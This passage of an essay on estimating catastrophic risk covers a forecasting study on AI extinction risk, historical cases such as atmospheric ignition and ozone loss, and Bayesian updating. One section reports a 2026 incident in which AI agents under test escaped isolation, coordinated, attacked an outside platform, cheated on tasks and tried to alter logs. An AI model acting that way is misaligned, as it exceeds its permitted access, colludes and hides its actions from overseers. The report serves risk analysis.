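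The gap narrowed when the organizers asked about less extreme outcomes. The sceptics' median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, about ten times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32%. So part of the sceptics' doubt was about whether AI would kill the last survivors, but the two groups still disagreed widely about the less extreme outcome.

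It narrowed further over longer periods. The organizers asked about a cluster of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Sceptical median | Concerned median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

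(Each row gives a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.) The sceptics thought such an outcome fairly likely, but probably centuries away. Their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

This agreement is easy to overstate, because two people who both say 35% may be thinking of quite different disasters, and forecasts about the year 2900 can't be checked in their lifetimes. The participants had also worked through a list of specific bad outcomes, a format that raises people's totals in laboratory experiments. Still, the answers show that someone can give a tiny estimate for extinction by 2100 and a substantial one for the wider cluster of bad outcomes. Many of the sceptics thought their own figures worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk "a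 high risk".

### Why the arguments changed so little

Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not explain the disagreement well. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried, but people who worry about a danger are more likely to read about it. Eighty hours of engagement hardly changed the sceptics' median, and at the end of the 2023 study, each group could list the other's main arguments in terms the other would mostly have recognized.

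A reader of *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute's summary, noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right. The sceptics' own list began with the argument that extinction would require many things to go wrong. If the sceptics never tried Soares's check of listing what must go right for humanity to survive, they missed a step that might have raised their estimates.

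Different priors could also sustain the disagreement without anyone making a mistake. The initial medians, 0.1% and 25%, correspond to odds of 1 to 999 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 333. If both groups assign the same likelihood ratio to each new fact, their odds will always differ by that factor. By the end, the factor was about 208.

Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people can't disagree if they share priors and their final estimates and rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of shared priors is doubtful in practice. It looks doubtful here, because the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans reached new continents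 and many large mammals died out. Neither starting point is a strong basis for a probability estimate, since most slow changes in history didn't involve machines that could outthink people, and the extinctions all involve the same intelligent species.

The groups also differed in how far they trusted arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that sceptics can simply point to the historical record, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain it, which takes a longer argument. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for their length, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that this argument isn't good enough. Those records would be stronger evidence if they covered similar questions, but most of the evidence on forecasting skill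 comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, that people searched for evidence confirming their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback receded. In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside debates about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had worked with their intellectual opponents, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said no one's had and 41% said it was complicated.

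The sceptics may have been right not to be persuaded by a plausible story. Asking what would change their minds is one way to tell this apart from stubbornness. The organizers asked how they would respond if METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group found by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10.

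Someone at 0.1% also has to expect most evidence to leave them near that figure. Their present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, it would already have to be higher than 0.1%. A reasonable sceptic would therefore have predicted the lack of movement, though a stubborn one would have behaved the same way.

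Other answers look less like independent judgment. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which for the sceptics meant other superforecasters. The concerned group's estimate would drop from 25% to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, but that wouldn't move the median sceptic at all. Following people whose reasoning you trust can be sensible, since they may have learned something new, but a group whose members all wait for one another can go a long time without changing its estimates.

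The exact size of the small figures is also somewhat doubtful. When the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are more used to such numbers, so the format would probably affect them less, though it may still have some effect.

The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what the sceptics' estimate should have been. Different starting points and distrust of long arguments seem to explain much of the gap. The missing argument about survival suggests that at least some sceptics should have changed their estimates more than they did.

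### How their short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Three of the AI questions were about standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions on long texts).

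| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result was between two and four times as probable on the experts' forecasts. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. They aren't independent, since all four reflect faster progress in language models, so the combined ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single result.

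Even a large ratio here would directly change a sceptic's estimate of extinction very little. The sceptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI by 2100 a 90% chance. Raising that to 100% multiplies the probability of any scenario that requires powerful AI by only 1.1, which would raise an estimate of 0.12% to 0.13%. The timing may matter more. Some sceptics had argued that 2100 was too soon for AI to become dangerous enough. If powerful AI arrives decades earlier than they expected, the later steps have more time to happen and people have less time to prepare.

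The experts expected faster progress, which made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

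The "no change" rule did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Years without a catastrophe barely help to choose between extinction estimates of 0.38% and 3% by 2100, just as centuries without a billion-death famine barely helped the listener. Correct forecasts of next year's power cuts also don't show whether the listener should put the chance of the famine at one in a million or 35 in a million.

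The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of each long-term danger. A sceptic therefore can't cite accuracy as a reason to trust the low figure, and the superforecasters' mistakes about AI benchmarks don't show that 3% is right.

### Estimates and evidence in 2026

Prominent people in AI still give very different estimates of the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several in 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, put the chance at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put it at 10% to 25%. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy had said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, another pioneer, considered it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people who give such figures mean extinction, and others mean a loss of control over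 society. Hinton called all such figures wild guesses. These estimates come from a handful of famous people, so they can't show whether researchers in general have changed theirs since the tournament.

An incident in July 2026 provided a real case to set beside the theory, which the sceptics had asked for. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws when some of them broke into Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had discovered a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. Agents joined in although they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, and some looked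 for ways to alter the records of their actions.

AI takeover scenarios usually require systems that are capable enough, act against the limits people set, work together, and hide what they are doing. The incident is directly relevant to these steps because it showed that such behaviour also occurs outside thought experiments.

But a takeover also needs AI systems that can keep hold of resources, survive attempts to shut them down and gain enough power to overcome humanity. The incident is at most weak evidence about any of these. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. METR concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored, which is very different from wanting power over people. METR's main findings don't include the three abilities in the sceptics' question, and the incident has no bearing on how hard it would be to kill everyone.

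How much an observed step should change a person's estimate depends on how likely they thought that step was. Under the rule for an observed step, a scenario's probability is divided by the probability the person had given to the step. Suppose a sceptic who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% thought every route to it required AI agents to work together against their instructions. If they had given that step a 10% chance, seeing it happen should raise their estimate to 1.2%. If they had given it 60%, their estimate should rise only to 0.2%. A concerned person who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and had given the step 90% should go to about 22%.

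The sceptics' answers in 2023 suggest a smaller change. The organizers asked about developers having to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it displayed power-seeking behaviour. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance by 2030 and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%. If they had considered it a necessary step towards catastrophe, the estimate should have risen twentyfold. They evidently thought that such an event could easily happen without a catastrophe following, or that a catastrophe could happen without it.

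METR's account is limited because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to use often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. It also differs on motive from The Decoder's earlier article, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions. That article mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more across the major AI companies, so this probably wasn't an isolated event. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers study what drove the worst ones. If agents break rules only to pass tests they can't otherwise pass, fixing the tests may remove most of the problem. But if they also break rules when their score isn't at stake, a sceptic would have a much stronger reason to raise the probability of the later steps.

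## Learn from catastrophes whose mechanisms were later checked

Nobody can yet say whether the sceptical forecasters put the danger from AI too low. We know much more about some older disaster scenarios because scientists have checked the individual steps. In 1942 physicists worried that an atomic bomb would set the air on fire, and calculations showed that it wouldn't. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gas in spray cans would damage the ozone layer. They were right, but the worst damage came in a place and through a reaction they hadn't described. A more recent warning about bacteria built from mirror-image molecules persuaded some of the people who had hoped to build them, but scientists are still arguing about it.

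### Ignition of the atmosphere

Before the summer of 1942, the American physicists working on the atomic bomb don't seem to have considered that it might ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller then noticed that the explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). That heat might fuse the nuclei of nitrogen, which makes up most of the air. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to make more nuclei fuse, and the fire could spread around the world.

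Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, checked whether the nuclei would fuse. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they have to collide at very high speed to fuse. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and thought that Teller was quickly convinced. Robert Oppenheimer had meanwhile taken the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed more experiments to be sure. But when the first bomb exploded in the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

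The best-known calculation came a year after the test, in a secret report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the air would lose that heat. Fusion gives its energy to fast-moving nuclei, which pass some of it to electrons, and the electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. The report called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

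safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain

As long as the factor is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it and the fire goes out.

The three physicists had no measurements, so they chose the most dangerous assumptions they could. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched and that each reaction put as much energy as possible into the air. The factor still never fell to 1. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. By the report's figures, heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would require completely consuming more than 1,000 tonnes of bomb material. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

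The report ended less confidently. It could not rule out a more complicated way for the air to keep burning, and it warned that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide harm through its shock and radioactivity. It called for further work because the argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis.

Later work supported the report's conclusion. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody directly told the physicists taking the measurements why the results mattered. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. Igniting the sea would require a bomb of 20 million megatons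 and 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains.

Checking one step could rule out the whole danger because every way of igniting the atmosphere needs fusion to supply energy faster than the air loses it, no matter who sets off the bomb or where. By contrast, when the physicist ruled out the solar storm in the famine example, other ways of losing the satellites remained. The deliberately pessimistic assumptions also helped, because if the reaction dies out even when nuclei fuse as easily as possible, nobody needs to know exactly how easily they fuse.

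Ord is less reassured by how the physicists reached their decision before Trinity. They worked in secret, with no outside review, and they wanted the bomb to succeed. Ord thinks such a calculation should have less than a 1% chance of containing a major error. He doubts that this one met that standard, since American weapons scientists later got the yield of Castle Bravo wrong by a factor of three. An error that large would have eliminated the margin of 1.6. At the temperatures real bombs produce, nitrogen nuclei almost never fuse, so the error would hardly have mattered, but the physicists had much less evidence for this in 1945 than they had ten years later.

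The probability people often quote for this case is a poor one to learn from. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton had approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Other accounts give three in a million, about nine times as high, and Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* treats the figure as the highest risk Compton would accept, not as an estimate. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of ignition. The 1946 calculation compared two rates and didn't produce a probability. Any remaining risk came almost entirely from the chance that the argument was wrong. Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations, which may explain why Compton was still worried years after his colleagues had stopped.

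### Ozone and chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans because they don't burn, poison people or react with much. In the early 1970s the chemist James Lovelock detected small amounts of CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. He and two colleagues wrote in 1973 that the gases' presence there posed no conceivable hazard. This was a natural conclusion given what people then knew about CFCs.

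A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs were dangerous precisely because they are so stable. Nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys them, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone, the gas that shields life on the ground from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light:

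Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule and forms chlorine monoxide. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine. A single chlorine atom can therefore destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before something else captures it.

Manufacturers answered that this was only a hypothesis and that nobody had seen CFCs destroy ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Other critics suggested that some unknown process removed CFCs from the lower atmosphere, or that volcanoes put more chlorine into the stratosphere than industry did.

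Scientists could test each step of the theory separately. Lovelock's measurements already suggested that most of the CFCs ever released were still in the air. In 1975, instruments carried by balloons found CFCs in the stratosphere, thinning out with height much as the theory predicted. Soon afterwards, other instruments found chlorine monoxide. Any of these measurements could have refuted the theory. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had clearly observed a loss of ozone.

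The size of the danger was much harder to determine. Chemists realized in 1976 that much of the chlorine would be bound up in a fairly harmless compound called chlorine nitrate, and laboratories kept revising their measurements of how fast the reactions occurred. The US National Academy of Sciences repeatedly estimated how much ozone the world would eventually lose if emissions continued.

| Year of the estimate | Eventual loss of ozone |
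|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

The best estimates of future ozone loss had been falling for five years when Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in 1985 that October ozone above their Antarctic station had dropped by about a third in roughly a decade. A NASA satellite had recorded the loss too, but the programmers had in effect given a loss on that scale a near-zero prior by writing software that flagged such low readings as probable errors.

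Molina and Rowland's reactions could not explain the ozone hole. The reactions implied a gradual loss of ozone around the world, greatest at a height of about 40 kilometres. The hole opened every spring over Antarctica, mostly below 25 kilometres, where there are too few free oxygen atoms for the second reaction to keep the cycle going.

In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that the missing chemistry took place on clouds that form in the stratosphere during the polar winter. Chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride normally hold chlorine in a form that doesn't destroy ozone, and the discovery of chlorine nitrate's role in the stratosphere had once made the danger look smaller. On the surface of the cloud particles, however, the two compounds react and release chlorine gas, which the returning spring sunlight splits into atoms. The chlorine atoms then destroy ozone through a different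 cycle, which needs no loose oxygen atoms.

The revised theory made a prediction that its rivals didn't. Without one, it might have been worthless as evidence, a story that gained a new detail to answer each objection. Some researchers thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others blamed nitrogen compounds created during a peak in the sun's activity. Only the chlorine theory required huge amounts of chlorine monoxide inside the hole. In 1987 a NASA research aircraft flew into the hole from Chile and found more than a hundred times the normal level, rising sharply where the ozone fell. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the phase-out of CFCs, while the flights were still going on.

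The original sketch therefore correctly described how CFCs release chlorine in the stratosphere but gave an incomplete account of what the chlorine does there. Someone who relied on the 1984 estimate would have expected ozone loss of a few per cent, many decades away. That may have been reasonable given the reactions chemists knew about, but the damage came through related reactions that nobody had included. An allowance for unknown reactions would have moved the estimate in the right direction, though nobody in 1984 had a good way to decide how large it should be.

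### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and evolution can't produce one from existing life.

For years, most of the scientists who discussed mirror life saw it mainly as an opportunity. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a 2019 workshop where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose it as a project the US National Science Foundation should fund. The foundation awarded two grants in 2019, totaling nearly $4 million, for work towards mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

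A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted in Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025), had already warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone planning to make it should think this through first. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes that the argument seemed almost purely theoretical 20 years ago. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who attended the 2019 workshop, recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist was there.

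Immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses and many of the microbes that prey on bacteria. If neither immune systems nor these predators could recognize a mirror bacterium, it might infect a wide range of species and spread largely unchecked.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began studying the risk from mirror cells with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described it to Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman took it to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists with the same hope, but none of them could find a flaw. By late 2023 a larger group was trying to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence.

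Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first saw little to worry about, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. Hand then realized that the cells that first detect an invader use receptors that depend on handedness, so the body might never mount a proper immune response. Other members of the group considered whether a mirror bacterium would starve because the food around it had the wrong handedness. They concluded that it might not, because many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness. Chemists and cell biologists also learned how far each other's fields had advanced, which made building such a cell seem less remote.

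In December 2024 the group published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that most of them had started out sceptical, and that some had had the long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought the ability to make mirror life was probably at least a decade away and recommended that nobody make it unless compelling evidence showed it wouldn't be extremely dangerous. They gave no probability of catastrophe, and being unable to rule one out is compatible with a wide range of probabilities.

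Their change of mind is better evidence than an inventive friend's story. Kate Adamala had shared in one of the 2019 grants, and Glass came to fear that 20 years of his own work had helped prepare a disaster. People in that position have good reason to look for a mistake in the argument. But the 38 signatures aren't 38 independent checks, because many signatories heard the argument from the same few colleagues, and anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign. The checks are most informative where specialists examined different steps, as Hand did with the immune system.

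Critics have attacked several of those steps. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, objects mainly to the first. Zhu (2025) argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science and that limits on basic research would be premature. This lowers the chance of a catastrophe in the next few years, but doesn't affect how dangerous a mirror bacterium would be if somebody made one.

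Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist, disputes a later step. He predicted in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and wouldn't survive well. Adamala and colleagues agree that the bacteria would find it harder to use some foods, but think that having fewer predators might make up for it. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

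Other objections concern immunity. A reader of the forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* put the chance below 1% that a mirror copy of a bacterium would threaten humans meaningfully more than the original, because antibodies can recognize all sorts of unnatural substances. That was Hand's first reaction too, but it doesn't address the problem of detection. Adamala and colleagues also cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies. Zhu makes a better point, that a whole bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than mirror proteins alone because it also carries complex sugars whose handedness is less uniform in known life.

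According to slides from a National Academies workshop, the proposed hazards of mirror life rest mostly on two assumptions, that it would have few predators and that immune systems wouldn't recognize it. Both are extrapolations from separate molecules to a whole organism in the wild. The most direct test would be to build the organism, which the worried scientists want to prevent, but experiments with harmless mirror molecules could reduce some of the doubt.

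In 2026 people agree much more about what to do than about the size of the risk. Two scientists who helped write the warning said in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and several large foundations refuse to fund work towards a mirror microbe. But scientists still disagree about which research should stop. Adamala would stop before anyone builds a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, while Zhu wants to develop one to make drugs. Esvelt told Ornes that nobody has seriously weakened the argument that mirror bacteria could cause a catastrophe, but Ellington ranked the danger about 382nd on a list of threats to humanity.

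### What the surviving sketches had in common

An expert author and a plausible mechanism were not enough to make a scenario true. Teller knew as much about fusion as Rowland knew about chlorine, and nitrogen nuclei do release energy when they fuse. The ignition sketch also made a clear claim that physicists could check, and this helped them reject it. Being easy to test therefore doesn't make a sketch more likely to be true.

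The ozone sketch did better because its early steps rested on measurements made for other reasons, such as Lovelock's discovery of CFCs over the Atlantic. New observations then confirmed several of its predictions, and the later correction relied on polar clouds that were already known. The mirror bacteria sketch has some of the same strengths. Hand's answer to the antibody objection used established facts about immune cells, and other specialists tried and failed to refute the argument. The mirror bacteria sketch is weakest where nobody has observed anything similar, such as a whole mirror organism living in soil or in an animal.

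The friend's famine sketch has been tested much less than any of these. Its claims about clocks and networks can be tested by measurement, but nobody has yet tried to refute them. It also lacks a limit like the one that ruled out ignition. The closest equivalent would be proof that local food could outlast any possible blackout, because a famine happens only if food runs out, whatever caused the blackout.

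We can't tell from these cases how often frightening sketches turn out to be true. Of the two settled cases, one was false and one was largely right, but they aren't a representative sample. People remember the ozone warning because the damage happened, and the ignition scare because a few physicists had to consider whether their test would end the world. They have forgotten most of the alarming ideas that somebody quickly dismissed. Suppose scientists had proposed 1,000 catastrophic mechanisms and 10 were real. If we remembered nine of the real ones and 10 of the other 990, almost half of the cases we remembered would be real, although the true rate was 1%.

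The same selection affects the features that seem to go with success, since a forgotten sketch may have had all of them and still been wrong. As with the collider, the list also can't include a catastrophe that left no one to compile it. To get a usable base rate, someone would have to collect every catastrophic mechanism that scientists proposed in some period, without knowing how each turned out, and then track the outcomes.

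## Decide what to check and what to do while the estimate is small

The listener can't investigate every step of the famine sketch at once. They should start with a step where a study might produce a figure several times higher or lower than the current one, because that would change the total most.

The friend's own route stood at 6 in a million. Three studies of it might turn out as follows, again with invented numbers.

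| What the study looks at | Present figure | Possible findings | Friend's route afterwards, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often storms disable the satellites | 0.05 | 0.08 (25% chance) or 0.04 (75%) | 9.6 or 4.8 |
| Whether the networks fail without the signal | 0.3 | 0.9 (25%) or 0.1 (75%) | 18 or 2 |
| Whether the outage lasts for months | 0.02 | 0.1 (18%) or 0.002 (82%) | 30 or 0.6 |

The outage study could multiply the estimate by five or divide it by ten, while the storm study would hardly change it. The probability of the least likely step could rise by the largest factor, but studying that step is useful only if its probability is uncertain. If the 0.02 came from long records of how quickly operators restart failed grids, another study would probably give 0.02 again.

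One study can also change the estimates for more than one step. Suppose, as before, that the networks have a 25% chance of being fragile, and that fragile networks also take longer to restart. A test that showed whether they are fragile would then move the estimate for the friend's route to about 23 in a million if they are, or 0.2 in a million if they aren't, which is nearly as far as the outage study would move it. The test might also be much easier to carry out, since engineers can cut a regional network off from the signal and watch what happens, but they can't black out a continent to see how long repairs take.

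### Why the expected result must equal the present estimate

The listener can't choose the 18% freely. If the outage study must find either 0.1 or 0.002, and q is the chance that it finds 0.1, then

q × 0.1 + (1 − q) × 0.002 = 0.02

which makes q about 0.18. The same weights applied to the totals of 30 and 0.6 in a million give an average of 6 in a million, the estimate the listener already holds.

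This is the same weighted average as in the formula for argument error, with the study's two findings in place of a sound and an unsound argument. If the listener thought the two findings equally likely, the present figure for the step should be 0.051, and the figure for the friend's route should already be about 15 in a million. *Updating for Externalists* describes how people who break this rule can delude themselves by designing experiments that are guaranteed to raise their confidence in a claim whether or not it is true.

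Only the probability-weighted average of the possible new estimates has to equal the current one. The listener can be 82% sure that the outage study will lower the estimate, because the less likely result would raise it much more than the likely one would lower it. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that many people wrongly take a steady drift in someone's forecasts as a sign of bad reasoning. If you think a president has a 60% chance of re-election, the next piece of news is more likely than not to favour the president. Good news might move you to 63% and bad news to 54%, which average 60% if good news is twice as likely.

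Forecasts with a deadline tend to fall as time passes without the event. After ten years without a severe solar storm, about half of the danger period has passed, and the estimate for the friend's route should be down to about 3 in a million. If a storm comes and disables the satellites, the estimate will jump to 120 in a million.

### When future worry is due now

Carlsmith applied this rule to AI in 2023, after GPT-4 had made many people more worried about catastrophe. That reaction makes sense for people the model surprised. But someone who had expected a model that good should already have factored in most of that worry.

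Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that some future model will be alarmingly capable. You would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so your estimate today should be 42%. But while the model is still hypothetical, you may say 20% for the alarming case, which makes your estimate 18%. Carlsmith points out that you could lose money this way. You would agree today that, if the alarming model arrives, you will sell someone a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. Once the model arrived, you would think the ticket was worth $50.

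He thought he had made this mistake himself. In his report, he put the chance of powerful AI systems at 65% and the chance of catastrophe at 5%, which implies only about an 8% chance of catastrophe once the systems exist. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest, which gave him a reason to raise his estimate.

The rule also limits how often an estimate can rise steeply. The chance that your credence will later be x times as high can be at most 1 in x, because otherwise those cases alone would push your average future credence above your present one. The outage study has an 18% chance of multiplying the listener's estimate by five, which is within the limit of 20%. Carlsmith considers someone who accepts an estimate Thorstad once gave for doom from AI, one in five million. Reaching 1% would be a 50,000-fold rise, so this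 person must think the chance of ever being that worried is at most 1 in 50,000. If a few respected papers on the danger would move them to 1%, they have to be almost certain that nobody will publish such papers.

The listener can try this on the famine. Suppose they expect that, on the evening after the satellites fail, they would put the chance of famine at 1%. The satellites have a 5% chance of failing, so the present estimate should be at least 500 in a million, unless 1% would be an overreaction to the failure.

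Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more. But he gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate today because of that. The experiments on imagination suggest that the listener's 1% could come from a similar fear. If the listener can say what they would have learned by that evening, such as how many transformers the storm had burned out, they can judge how likely that news is and include it in their estimate now. If they would only be more frightened, they should leave the estimate unchanged.

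The argument also allows some predictable increases in worry. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign will tell you so after a mile. You should expect to see no sign and to raise your estimate of dying, but only from 8% to 10%.

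Finally, people rarely have worked out what they expect their own future estimates to be. Someone asked for the chance that the next US president will be a potato may say one in 10^50 and a moment later one in 10^40. Nobody should hold them to the first number. If a person finds that an old estimate was far too low, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and adopting the better estimate, even if their old figures implied that they would almost certainly never make that change.

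### Why hard questions keep their worry

Garfinkel (2022) argues in *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* that dangers we can study usually turn out to be less serious than they first seemed, while our worry about dangers we can't study stays at its initial level. This claim is easy to mistake for a prediction that our worry about speculative risks will grow.

He illustrates this with two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of being the kind that always pays and a 90% chance of being the kind that never does, and the player can't see the payouts. The first has a model number, so the player can ring the manufacturer. The second has no markings. Most likely, the player soon learns that the first machine never pays, but still gives the second a 10% chance. It is then rational to prefer the second machine, even though it probably never pays either. Similarly, people may worry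 more about misaligned AI than about climate change partly because climate scientists can use tested models and records of past temperatures.

One reader thought that 10% was too high for a first impression. If 99 out of 100 such worries fall to 1% on closer study and the other proves certain, the right starting figure is about 2%. Garfinkel answered that he meant only the most plausible dangers, and that a worry such as the collapse of honeybee populations should start below 1%. His argument therefore can't justify a high starting figure, though it explains why a high figure might persist. It also implies that when we rank dangers by how much they worry us, we are partly ranking them by how hard they are to study. Most steps of the famine scenario are relatively easy to study, because engineers can inspect clocks and measure how long repairs take.

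### What 12 in a million can justify

When the listener added two more ways of losing the satellites and kept 0.02 for the long outage, the total was 12 in a million. (The grid engineer's figure raised it to 14.) Since the catastrophe would kill a billion people, a total of 12 in a million means 12,000 expected deaths over the 20 years, compared with 1,000 at the listener's first estimate.

An individual has little reason to change their life over this risk. The famine would kill about one person in eight, so a person's chance of dying in it is about 1.5 in a million. That is about the same as the risk of death from driving 750 miles, using the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's estimate of about one in a million for every 500 miles. A government responsible for everyone has more reason to act, and it can compare measures against the famine with other ways of saving lives.

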